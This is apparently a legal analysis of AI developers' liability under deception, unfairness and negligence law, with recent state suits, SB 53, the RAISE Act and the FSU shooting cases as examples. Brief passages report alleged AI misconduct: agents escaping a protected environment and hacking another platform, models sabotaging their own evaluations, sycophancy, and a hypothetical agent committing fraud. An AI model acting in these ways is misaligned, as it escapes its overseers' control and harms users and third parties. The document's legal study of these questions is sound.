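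The evidence for the alleged falsehoods is uneven. Florida cites a study in which AI assistants misrepresented the news in about 45% of their answers, but the study covered several companies' assistants and doesn't show what OpenAI told consumers about accuracy. ChatGPT also displays a notice that it can make mistakes, although Florida objects that OpenAI's advertisements do not. The allegation about testing has better support. Florida repeats the Raines' allegation about the one-week evaluation of GPT-4o, and adds that OpenAI's own preparedness team later called the process "squeezed." For a deception claim, Florida must connect this to something OpenAI told the public about its testing, plausibly its published Preparedness Framework, which called for extensive evaluation of high-risk systems.

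OpenAI has so far answered mainly by describing its safeguards. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect. It also asked for policies covering the whole industry instead of one company. In August, it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails and parental controls. These measures could help OpenAI against an unfairness claim, but they help less against a deception claim unless they made the company's statements true when it made them.

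Politics may affect how the states pursue these cases. Of the eight attorneys general who sued in October, all but Arizona's are Republicans. Klibanoff (2026) points out in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Elon Musk, whose AI business competes with OpenAI, was backing the Texas attorney general's campaign for the US Senate. Neither fact is evidence for or against the states' claims.

The states' demands have grown beyond what a deception claim can easily support. In June, Florida asked for an order to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and from collecting young children's data without parental consent. OpenAI could obey the first part by changing its advertising. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that on September 28 the state asked the court to stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors or developing models without third-party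 guardrails. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists that request as under deliberation. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the October suits seek limits on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Correcting a false advertisement would not require any of these later measures, so the requests for them depend mostly on unfairness or on other claims, such as public nuisance.

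### Test more, describe the tests or say nothing

The FTC's deception cases over AI have mostly involved smaller companies and specific claims. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency said independent tests had found 53% accuracy on general text. In 2024 it acted against Evolv, which sold AI weapons scanners to schools, for overstating what the scanners could detect. Both companies settled and accepted limits on their claims, but the settlements did not require them to build better detectors.

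Suppose a developer calls its chatbot "thoroughly tested" after a week of tests, most of which were single questions. It can make the claim true by testing more, replace it with an accurate description of the tests, or delete it. If the claim adds $30 million to the company's profits, but a false claim carries a 40% chance of a $100 million penalty, then keeping the false claim costs the company $10 million on average. The table shows the expected gain or loss from each choice, in millions of dollars, in three sets of circumstances.

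| Choice | Testing costs $15 million | Testing costs $25 million | Testing costs $35 million and an accurate description drives customers away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the false claim | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Test thoroughly and keep the claim | **+15** | +5 | −5 |
| Describe the short tests accurately | +10 | **+10** | −8 |
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Making the false claim is the company's worst choice in every column, so deception law achieves its main aim. But the company tests more only in the first column. Its decision depends on what testing costs and what customers will pay for it, not on how much harm the testing would prevent. Parents may pay for a chatbot that a company has tested for conversations about suicide, but few customers will pay extra for a test of whether it could help a stranger build a weapon.

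An accurate description of testing is still useful because it lets customers and outside experts judge the testing. Texas required something similar in a 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals AI summaries of patients' records and had advertised a very low rate of serious errors. If Pieces advertises such figures again, it must explain how it calculated them or have an independent auditor support them.

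In Law360's *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026), lawyers warn that any public content, including blog posts and interviews, could lead to a claim under the Texas statute. Even calling a technology "safe" could lead to a claim when the company only means to describe its priorities. A cautious general counsel might respond by asking the safety team to publish less about its work, including results that other developers could learn from.

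A company can be liable for what it leaves out, because an omission can make its other statements misleading. If a developer advertises a chatbot for homework and hides evidence that the chatbot encourages self-harm, the advertisement may be deceptive even if every word is true. Florida makes a similar argument about OpenAI's failure to warn.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies to disclose

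California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prevents large developers of the most capable models from staying silent about catastrophic risk. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. The statute prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that breaks these rules, or fails to follow its own framework, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

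New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, will impose similar duties on large developers. They will have 72 hours to report serious safety incidents to the state, compared with 15 days for most such incidents in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

If the risk in the hypothetical example were catastrophic, these laws would remove the last row of the table. In the third column, the developer would then do the additional testing, because it would lose $5 million by testing and $8 million by publishing a description of its poor tests. If publishing the description would cost only $3 million, the developer would publish it and test no further. Mandatory disclosure therefore leads to more testing only if a bad report costs the company more than improving it would.

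Neither statute sets a minimum amount of testing. A company can reduce its legal risk by making few specific promises in its framework, since it must keep the ones it makes. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, although they must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most of the harms in the state suits. It covers only single incidents that threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways. A chatbot that encourages one teenager's suicide does not qualify. A separate California law requires companion chatbot operators to publish how they respond to suicidal users, but it doesn't require them to describe all their safety tests, so firms can still say nothing about much of what a consumer chatbot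 can do wrong.

### Harmful designs without any false claim

In 1984, the FTC decided that International Harvester's silence about a tractor hazard was unfair but not deceptive. The company had not adequately warned farmers that hot fuel could spray out of the tank and burn them. An AI developer that deletes every safety claim from its website can likewise still be sued over the product it built.

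Unfairness can also reward testing directly. In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. One of its main complaints was that Rite Aid had not taken reasonable steps to test the system's accuracy before using it. The settlement barred the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Florida similarly alleges that offering ChatGPT "without adequate safety testing" is an unfair practice in itself. If courts accept this, saying nothing would no longer be worth zero in the hypothetical example, because the company could owe penalties for inadequate testing whatever it told customers.

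The federal unfairness test requires injury to consumers, and it is unclear whether that includes people who never used the product. Florida cites a 2025 shooting at Florida State University in which a student killed two people after allegedly asking ChatGPT about the gun and the busiest times on campus. The victims had no way to avoid the danger, but they were not OpenAI's customers in that conversation. The Florida Attorney General argues that the harms are unfair to "consumers or innocent bystanders." A court that follows the federal wording might disagree. It would also have to weigh the injuries against ChatGPT's benefits to its many other users, much as a jury does in a design defect case.

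In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the companies behind Character.AI and Gemini, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. The orders were part of an industry study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The FTC had published no findings by the end of that year. Such a study could lead to enforcement, but the FTC's priorities change with its leadership. In 2024 it took action against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, partly on the ground that the tool was unfair. In December 2025, under new leadership, it set aside the resulting order because it considered the order a burden on AI innovation.

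### The suit to stop frontier development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco under California's unfair competition statute. They want a judge to freeze the development of the most advanced models, which goes far beyond asking for safer chatbots. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits call five practices unlawful, including the development of artificial general intelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves.

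The states accuse OpenAI of telling the public that its product is safe, while the nonprofits rely on what the companies have said about danger. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites Anthropic's recent warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. As evidence that the danger is real, it describes a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents allegedly escaped a protected environment and hacked another company's platform. The nonprofits say OpenAI did not notice for days.

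An accurate warning helps protect an honest developer from a deception claim, but it can also help a plaintiff prove that the developer knew its conduct was dangerous. Company leaders may respond by speaking more cautiously. SB 53 limits how much they can withhold, because it requires large developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk.

The nonprofits face serious obstacles. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the California statute have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. The state's highest court made this easier for organizations in 2023, when it held that diverting staff time to fight a harmful practice can count as such a loss. The plaintiffs can't recover damages, so they are asking only for an injunction. California judges can decline to grant one if it would require them to decide complex economic policy, and they may well refuse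 a freeze on frontier AI for that reason. As of November 13, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

A total freeze therefore looks unlikely. Even a small chance of one could worry a company's leaders, but engineers could not infer from it which safeguard to build. An order that let development continue under specific conditions, such as proof that agents stay contained during testing, would be much more useful to them.

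### Is the standard too vague for engineers?

The items on Florida's list of unfair practices vary in how useful they are to engineers. An engineer can act on the allegations that ChatGPT lacks age verification and parental consent, or that it uses emotional language to win users' trust. "Adequate safety testing" is much less helpful because it doesn't specify which dangers to test for, how long the simulated conversations should be or what failure rate is acceptable.

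Courts have heard this objection in data security cases. The hotel company Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told it what security the unfairness standard required. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected the argument, partly because the statute requires companies to weigh costs and benefits and hackers had already broken into Wyndham's systems three times. But in 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical testing company, to maintain a reasonable data security program, because it found the order too vague to enforce.

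These decisions suggest that a state can punish a developer under a broad standard but must specify what the developer has to do next. An order that prohibits self-improving models until OpenAI demonstrates their alignment with human values would probably be too vague to enforce, as the LabMD order was, because researchers have no agreed test for alignment. An order to verify ages, or to have a named outside group run specified tests before each release, would be easier to enforce.

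A general standard also has the advantage that it can cover unforeseen problems without a new statute. Detailed chatbot rules written in 2022 would probably have concentrated on offensive language and false information, and might have missed excessive flattery or agents that break out of a test environment. Settlements can then add detail to the general standard, as they did for data security, but that process took many years. GPT-4o, Florida's main example of rushed testing, came out in May 2024, and by the time the state sued two years later, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5.

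## Negligence and hazard evaluations

Negligence law requires a company to take reasonable care, a standard as broad as the unfairness test. It covers everything a developer does, including work that customers never see, such as protecting a model's weights from thieves. A hazard evaluation, which tests whether a model can or will do something dangerous, therefore probably helps a defendant more in a negligence case than under the other four doctrines.

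### What a plaintiff has to prove

Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company that releases a powerful AI system without carefully checking how people might misuse it or adding reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, a criminal uses the system to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of property damage. To win compensation, the owner of some ruined machines would have to prove duty, breach, causation and injury.

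Duty means that the company owed the owner some care. The law professor Bryan Choi writes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that defendants seldom dispute duty, because modern courts recognize a general duty not to create unreasonable risks. The worm case is harder than most because a criminal did the damage. People ordinarily have no duty to prevent someone else's crime, with exceptions such as when they made the danger worse. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to disagree about AI misuse, as they already do about whether gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings.

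Breach is a failure to take the care that the law requires. The owner would point to the missing evaluation and the missing safeguards.

To prove causation, a plaintiff must show that the damage would not have happened without the developer's carelessness and that it was reasonably foreseeable. The first is hard to show if a criminal who misused the developer's model could have got the same help from a rival's model. On the second, developers will struggle to call misuse unforeseeable when they publicly warn about it.

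The ruined machines count as an injury. If the company had skipped the evaluation but nobody had misused the system, there would be no claim. Choi compares this to a driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone. The driver may get a ticket, but nobody can sue.

### How much care is reasonable

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, deciding a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, expressed reasonable care as a formula. A precaution is due if

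*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of that harm. In the earlier example of the escaped worm, containment costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion loss by one percentage point. *P* × *L* is $100 million, so the company is careless if it does without containment. The formula counts the whole $10 billion, even though the company in that example could pay only half of it.

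Jurors don't normally get the formula. California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, defines negligence as "the failure to use reasonable care to prevent harm to oneself or to others." It tells jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Lawyers can argue about the likelihood of the harm, its severity and the burden of preventing it, but jurors weigh these without a calculation, and a developer can't work out in advance what they will decide.

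The AI policy organization Fathom objects that people without expertise will decide, perhaps ten years later, which evaluations a company should have run in a very young field. By then, Fathom argues, companies will learn little from the verdict about what to do next. This is a fair objection to relying on juries for technical detail, but it is weaker when the failure is basic. A verdict that a company should have tested its chatbot in long conversations would still be useful after that chatbot was retired.

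### Conduct that a jury can reward

Jurors in a negligence case judge the company's conduct, so they can consider precautions that are not part of the model. A hazard evaluation can reveal a danger while there is still time to fix it, and it is also evidence of care. But a company that finds a danger and releases the model anyway may be worse off in court than if it had never looked.

A court can also consider how a company released a model when deciding whether it was negligent. Anthropic gave one powerful recent model only to selected organizations, including operators of critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. OpenAI has asked users to verify their identity before using its models for high-risk cybersecurity work. If a developer gave everyone immediate access to a model with similar hacking abilities, a plaintiff could cite these restrictions as feasible precautions.

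Ramakrishnan points out that the need to prove causation can favor releasing a model's weights, which is the riskier kind of release. Logs may show that a model on the developer's servers helped with a cyberattack, but if criminals download the weights, victims may never find out which model they used. Under negligence law, the developer has to weigh the advantage of being harder to trace against the risk that a jury will find the open release careless, a risk that strict liability would remove.

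The closest precedent that Ramakrishnan cites for the security of model weights is *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's highest court recognized that whoever holds anthrax has a duty to guard against a thief who might kill people with it. The same duty could plausibly apply to the developer of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. It would cover transport as well as storage. OpenAI's representatives, for example, delivered the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases with an armed escort.

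A negligence claim can depend on whether the developer monitored the model after release. Ramakrishnan wants courts to be wary of suits over information that is useful to most people and dangerous to a few. But he would not rule out a claim if a model gave a suicidal user dangerous information and the developer had failed to install readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of distress.

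### Industry custom

A developer can partly infer the standard of care from its competitors' practices. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow the industry's safety customs as strong evidence of negligence. If most leading developers test whether new models could help someone build biological weapons, a developer that skips those tests will have trouble justifying its decision.

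Following custom is not a complete defense. In 1932 Hand held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Radios were not yet customary on tugs, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. For AI, Choi writes that developers can't plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, but that courts would not expect them to adopt cutting-edge research not yet established in practice. An evaluation method that one university published last month is therefore probably optional, but it may become obligatory once several companies use it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, which could help plaintiffs show when a method has become common.

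Weak custom can lower the standard in the same way. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so each strongly influences what is customary. If they all cut their testing from months to a week, a plaintiff will find it harder to persuade a jury that a week was careless. Hand's tugboat decision lets the jury reject the custom, but the plaintiff still has to convince them that the entire industry tests too little.

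Choi would give custom even more weight. Courts judge doctors and lawyers by the established practices of their profession, and they accept minority schools of thought. Choi argues that this "customary care" standard may suit AI developers because their methods are changing quickly and experts disagree about which are best. Experts would have to explain in court what the industry does, and companies could still lose over obviously unacceptable practices. But the standard would give up most of the protection in the tugboat decision. If hardly any developers test whether a model sabotages its own evaluations, another developer could skip that test too without being found negligent.

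Official guidance doesn't yet offer jurors much of an alternative. Choi notes that the risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency, leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment.

### The case for liability without fault

Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the harm its model caused, no matter how careful the developer had been. Choi opposes this partly because it directs attention to the technology and away from the people who design, test and maintain it. Supporters reply that strict liability forces whoever knows most about a danger to use that knowledge or pay for the consequences. Choi thinks this works only if developers know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost. Otherwise, strict liability just penalizes releasing AI, though Choi concedes that people who think AI isn't ready for release should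 want that.

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes a developer pay for all the harm from a useful activity when the developer receives only part of the benefit. For example, a model's answers about safe doses of a common medicine help many people, but the developer earns very little from each one. If it had to pay whenever someone used an answer to harm themselves, it would make the model refuse far too often. Under negligence, it pays only if its decision to provide the information was unjustified.

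Ramakrishnan quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, the leading advocate of strict liability in this debate, as answering that governments should use grants, tax credits or prizes to reward the kinds of AI development that benefit the public. But a general subsidy wouldn't change the decision about medicine, because the developer would receive the money whether or not the model answered. Ramakrishnan says the government would need to reward particular capabilities in particular circumstances, and he doubts it could administer such a scheme. He seems to be right about everyday chatbot answers, but his argument is weaker for a capability such as designing new pathogens, which few people need.

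A narrower rule would apply strict liability only to capabilities that are abnormally dangerous. Courts already treat some activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, as abnormally dangerous, but they are reluctant to extend the category and generally don't apply it to sellers. It would also be hard to say where abnormal danger begins. Ramakrishnan compares finding flaws in simple code, finding flaws in sophisticated code and carrying out a cyberattack without human help. In his view, the only sensible way to draw the line is to weigh risks against justifications, which is what a negligence jury does anyway.

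Legislatures could still impose something close to strict liability. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes a Rhode Island bill, then pending, that would have made developers pay for certain injuries to people who had not used the model. Even a careful developer would have been liable if the model's conduct would have been negligent or intentional in a human.

### Unpredictable behavior and proof of causation

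Weil's strongest argument is about harms that nobody knows how to prevent. He claims that negligence law covers the precautions a company takes but not its decision to engage in a dangerous activity. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, he writes that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent." If no precaution would have worked, a court can't fault the developer for not taking one.

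Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would invite punitive damages if it defended releasing a dangerous model by telling a jury that it couldn't reduce the risk. He found no AI developer that had tried this defense. In *Raine*, for example, OpenAI answered that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly. Choi also thinks unpredictability is a poor defense, because liability requires only that the developer could foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact way it comes about.

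These replies work well for a model that nobody should have released, but less well for a chatbot that helps hundreds of millions of people and occasionally does something terrible. Such a chatbot is plainly not too harmful for anyone to use. If its benefits justify the release and the developer has taken every reasonable precaution, negligence law leaves the remaining losses with the victims. Weil's argument is stronger here, because strict liability would make the developer pay for those losses and so give it a reason to fund research into precautions that don't exist yet.

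Weil also argues that plaintiffs will find it too hard to prove causation. Suppose a model gives advice that physically harms someone, and the victim shows that the developer did too little testing. The victim must also show that more testing would have prevented the injury, perhaps because the developer would have found the flaw and fixed it. That may be impossible to prove when nobody fully understands the model.

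Ramakrishnan points out that courts have often relaxed this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that some acts are careless because they make a certain kind of accident more likely. If that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain did not try to rescue a sailor who had fallen overboard and whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. The court awarded full damages although no one could prove that a search would have saved him.

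By the same reasoning, a developer that skips a standard test for a known danger can't count on escaping liability by saying that the test might have found nothing. But judges can choose whether to be this lenient about proof of causation, and the leniency depends on strong evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan speculates that under strict liability, where plaintiffs would not have to present such evidence, judges might dismiss more cases in which causation is doubtful.

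### When the harm exceeds the firm's assets

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence is the better rule for disasters that would bankrupt the developer. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion of harm. A basic safety regime would cut the risk to 1%, an advanced one to 0.5% and a comprehensive one to 0.1%.

The table shows each regime's average cost to the firm, in millions of dollars, including both the regime itself and expected damages of up to $5 billion. The negligence columns assume that a firm owes nothing if it meets the standard of care and always pays if it falls short.

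| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Strict liability | Negligence, advanced regime required | Negligence, comprehensive regime required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | **60** | 60 | **60** |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | **50** | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 200 | 200 |

Under strict liability, the firm picks the basic regime. Moving to the advanced one would cost another $40 million and reduce expected damages by only $25 million, because the firm cannot lose more than its $5 billion. If the law requires the advanced regime, the firm adopts it, since $50 million buys complete protection from liability. But if the law requires the comprehensive regime, the firm ignores the standard and chooses the basic one.

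Hand's formula requires the comprehensive regime, which costs $150 million more than the advanced regime but prevents another $800 million of expected harm. In this example, a court would get the least safety by applying the formula correctly and more by setting the standard too low.

Negligence can't give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, although Ramakrishnan writes that it does so for both of the more expensive regimes, advanced and comprehensive. The firm's expected damages are only $100 million even with no safety regime, so no liability rule could make it worth spending $200 million on the comprehensive one. The firm would choose to meet the comprehensive standard only if it had more than $30 billion in assets. The incentive to adopt the advanced regime is also fragile. If juries are unpredictable, the firm will choose it over the basic regime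 only if doing so cuts its chance of losing in court from 100% to below 40%.

The largest developers have far more than $5 billion, so the problem arises for them only in bigger disasters. Weil would combine strict liability with punitive damages, which could make a company pay for catastrophic risk through smaller cases, where it can afford the damages.

### Lost money and emotional harm

Negligence law gives developers much less reason to prevent some kinds of harm than others. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent defrauds a stranger to do it. The stranger has suffered pure economic loss, which courts seldom compensate in negligence. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly approved a company's books, and a lender who relied on their report lost money. New York's highest court denied the lender's negligence claim because the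 lender had no special relationship with the accountants.

Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with a stock trader whose escaped parrot says intelligent-sounding things about the market. Anyone who loses money by following the parrot's tips has no claim against the trader for letting it escape. Existing doctrine treats the developer of the fraudulent agent the same way. However, Choi notes that a minority of courts allow claims for economic loss if they can limit the number of claimants. Courts have also allowed some claims over data breaches.

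The rules on emotional injury are similarly narrow. A plaintiff can usually recover for distress alone only in special situations, such as seeing a close relative killed or narrowly escaping physical injury. In 2011 a New Jersey court rejected the claims of vegetarians who were distressed after a restaurant served them meat. Under the same approach, if a chatbot draws a child into sexual conversations, the child may have no negligence claim without also suffering physical harm.

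A developer that cared only about negligence suits would therefore test its agents for violence and property damage before testing them for fraud. Ramakrishnan wants courts to close this gap by recognizing a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person took them. As partial support, he cites a 2023 decision in which New York's highest court let fraud victims sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee who cheated them. He rejects a general duty to avoid causing distress. That duty could make developers liable for retiring a model, since some users grieved when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

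### Bad behavior as evidence of carelessness

Plaintiffs with a good claim may still struggle to prove breach, because most people who understand advanced models have ties to the companies that build them. Ramakrishnan observes that former employees of leading developers founded many of the independent testing groups. Some of these founders probably still own shares in those developers, and the groups depend on the developers for access to models. Few experts with these ties may be willing to testify.

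Ramakrishnan proposes that egregious behavior by a model should count as evidence of breach. If a chatbot encouraged a user to kill himself, or endorsed a psychotic user's belief that his mother was plotting against him, the jury could find the developer careless without expert testimony. The idea extends the old rule of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets jurors infer negligence from the kind of accident that ordinarily results from negligence. A stronger version would require the developer to prove it was careful.

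Courts would have to decide what counts as egregious. Ramakrishnan suggests conduct that would be seriously unlawful for a human, violates clear expectations of safety, or contradicts the developer's own specific intentions for the model. The last criterion could lead developers to protect themselves by writing vaguer rules for their models.

Another drawback is that plaintiffs would have less reason to investigate how a company tested its model, and such investigations can expose dangerous practices. Ramakrishnan answers that it would be unfair to make injured people bear the burden of informing the public. He also expects plaintiffs to keep investigating, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can bring punitive damages.

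The proposal would make a developer's evaluation records more valuable, because the developer could still win by showing that it had tested for the behavior and responded sensibly to what it found. Strict liability would take away that defense.

### The Florida State University suits

The Florida State University shooting of April 17, 2025, which Florida cites in its own case against OpenAI, has also led to private lawsuits. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the alleged gunman, Phoenix Ikner, on what gun and ammunition to use and on where and when he would find the most potential victims. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was one of the two people killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026, and Elizabeth Mall, an injured bystander, sued in July. Another survivor, Reese Gourley, has also sued, according to *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026).

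The plaintiffs rely on the whole pattern of Ikner's questions. Joshi's complaint, as quoted by CyberScoop, alleges that the information Ikner wanted, taken "cumulatively," gave reason for concern that he planned to cause harm. Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT identified weapons from Ikner's uploads, explained how to operate them, discussed how many victims it takes to get national attention and told him when the student union was busy. It also alleges that ChatGPT did not adequately refuse, interrupt or report these conversations.

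OpenAI denies wrongdoing. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available online and did not encourage illegal activity. The company has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss one of the suits, arguing that it could not have foreseen the shooting and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A widow suing over the shooting has argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

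The ordinary rule that people need not prevent other people's crimes supports OpenAI's argument about duty. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which California's highest court held that a therapist must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. That decision doesn't bind Florida courts, and comparing OpenAI to a therapist is imperfect because a therapist has a limited number of patients and knows who they are, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users.

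To get around this problem, the plaintiffs can argue that ChatGPT increased the danger by answering Ikner's questions, and that OpenAI therefore did more than fail to warn. The anthrax decision may help them because it came from Florida's highest court and concerned a third party's crime. But anthrax is hard to get, whereas OpenAI says the information in ChatGPT's answers was easy to find. Even if the court recognizes a duty, the plaintiffs will have to show that the answers made a difference.

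### What a duty to warn would lead firms to build

Ikner's alleged questions about gun safety mechanisms and busy times on campus might each look harmless on their own. To recognize a threat, a developer would need software that examines a user's conversations together and people to review the results. The developer would also need a way to learn who and where the user is, and a procedure for contacting the police.

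OpenAI has described part of such a system in a statement quoted in Mall's complaint. The company says it sends the conversations of users who are planning to harm others to a small team, which can ban accounts and may refer imminent threats to the police. OpenAI published the statement four months after the shooting, so it doesn't show what the company was doing in April 2025.

False alarms would be the main difficulty. Suppose that 1,000 of 800 million weekly users are planning an attack. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else would flag 900 real threats and about 80,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged user in 90 would be dangerous. At five minutes per case, OpenAI would need roughly 170 full-time reviewers to avoid reporting large numbers of innocent users, such as novelists and hunters, to the police. It would also have to keep more conversations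 and collect more information about users' identity and location, which conflicts with the privacy duty to minimize personal data.

If courts instead based liability on ChatGPT's answers, developers would put more effort into refusals. They could build a model that withholds a building's busiest hours from a user who has asked about mass shootings. Refusing would be cheaper and less intrusive than reporting people to the police, but it would not alert anyone to the danger, and the user could look for the same information elsewhere.

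If a duty to warn applied only to threats a company knew about, the company could reduce its liability by monitoring less. A duty that also covered threats it should have discovered would remove that advantage, but jurors would then have to decide how closely a company should watch its users.

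## Why liability can discourage firms from testing for hazards

Liability can discourage a developer from running hazard evaluations before release, just as a narrow duty to warn could lead it to monitor its users less.

The argument has four premises:

1. A test may reveal a danger that is expensive to fix.
2. If the danger later injures someone, the developer's records will help the victim prove what caused the injury, and may support punitive damages.
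3. Without those records, the victim will often be unable to prove the case.
4. Evidence of careful testing doesn't protect a developer reliably enough to make up for this.

If all four are true, a developer that cares only about money may do better by not testing, or by not recording or publishing what it finds.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $100 million in injuries. A $2 million test would find the flaw, and fixing it would cost $30 million. If the developer never tests, victims can prove their case only 10% of the time. If it finds the flaw and releases the model unfixed, its records raise their chance of proving the case to 60%, and punitive damages raise the award to $300 million. The table gives average costs in millions of dollars.

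| Choice | Cost to the developer | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test | 2 | 20 |
| Test, and fix any flaw | 8 | 8 |
| Test, and release anyway | 38 | 22 |

Testing and fixing would save society $12 million, but it would cost the developer $6 million more than not testing. The developer would gain by testing only if people injured by an untested model won more than 40% of the time. Much of the disagreement about the argument is over how often they would win.

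### From toxic chemicals to AI models

The argument comes from research on toxic products. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. She partly blamed the courts for requiring plaintiffs to produce scientific research showing that a chemical could cause injuries like theirs. A worker who developed cancer decades after exposure could hardly do that research alone, since a single government study of a chemical took six to eight years. The manufacturer could do it, but would be creating evidence against itself. Wagner called the protection manufacturers gained by not testing "immunity for ignorance" and the liability they risked by testing a "penalty for knowledge."

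Manufacturers could not depend on good research as a defense either. Some states excused a manufacturer whose testing had been state of the art, but others did not, and plaintiffs usually chose where to sue. Even in a state that allowed this defense, a jury might decide that the testing had fallen slightly short.

The law professor Margaret Berger argued in the same year that a company may rationally conclude that testing and disclosure are against its interests. She proposed that plaintiffs in such cases no longer have to prove causation. She and Aaron Twerski later proposed a narrower claim that would let patients who could not prove that a drug had injured them recover damages for losing an informed choice. Bernstein (2005), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons from 'An American Tragedy'*, applied their criteria to Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that plaintiffs blamed for birth defects,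 and found that its manufacturer could have been held liable. Extensive research never established that Bendectin causes birth defects, which suggests that a rule meant to punish ignorance could also punish the makers of safe products.

Ramakrishnan thinks market pressure alone does much to discourage AI companies from testing for hazards, since bad results embarrass them, and that the prospect of lawsuits discourages them further. The problem may be worse for AI than for cars or chemicals, because regulators in those industries can demand tests and punish concealment. The public also depends on AI developers to study dangers that nobody yet understands well, such as a model that evades human control.

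### Open weights under two liability rules

Ramakrishnan's main AI example is publishing a model's weights, which leaves the developer without usage logs that could link the model to a cyberattack.

Suppose that hosting a model carries a 2% chance of an attack that does $1 billion in damage, and that victims could trace such an attack to the model 60% of the time. Publishing the weights doubles the chance to 4%, but victims could then trace the attack only 5% of the time. Under strict liability, the developer's expected damages are $12 million if it hosts the model and $2 million if it publishes the weights, so publishing saves it $10 million even though that makes an attack more likely.

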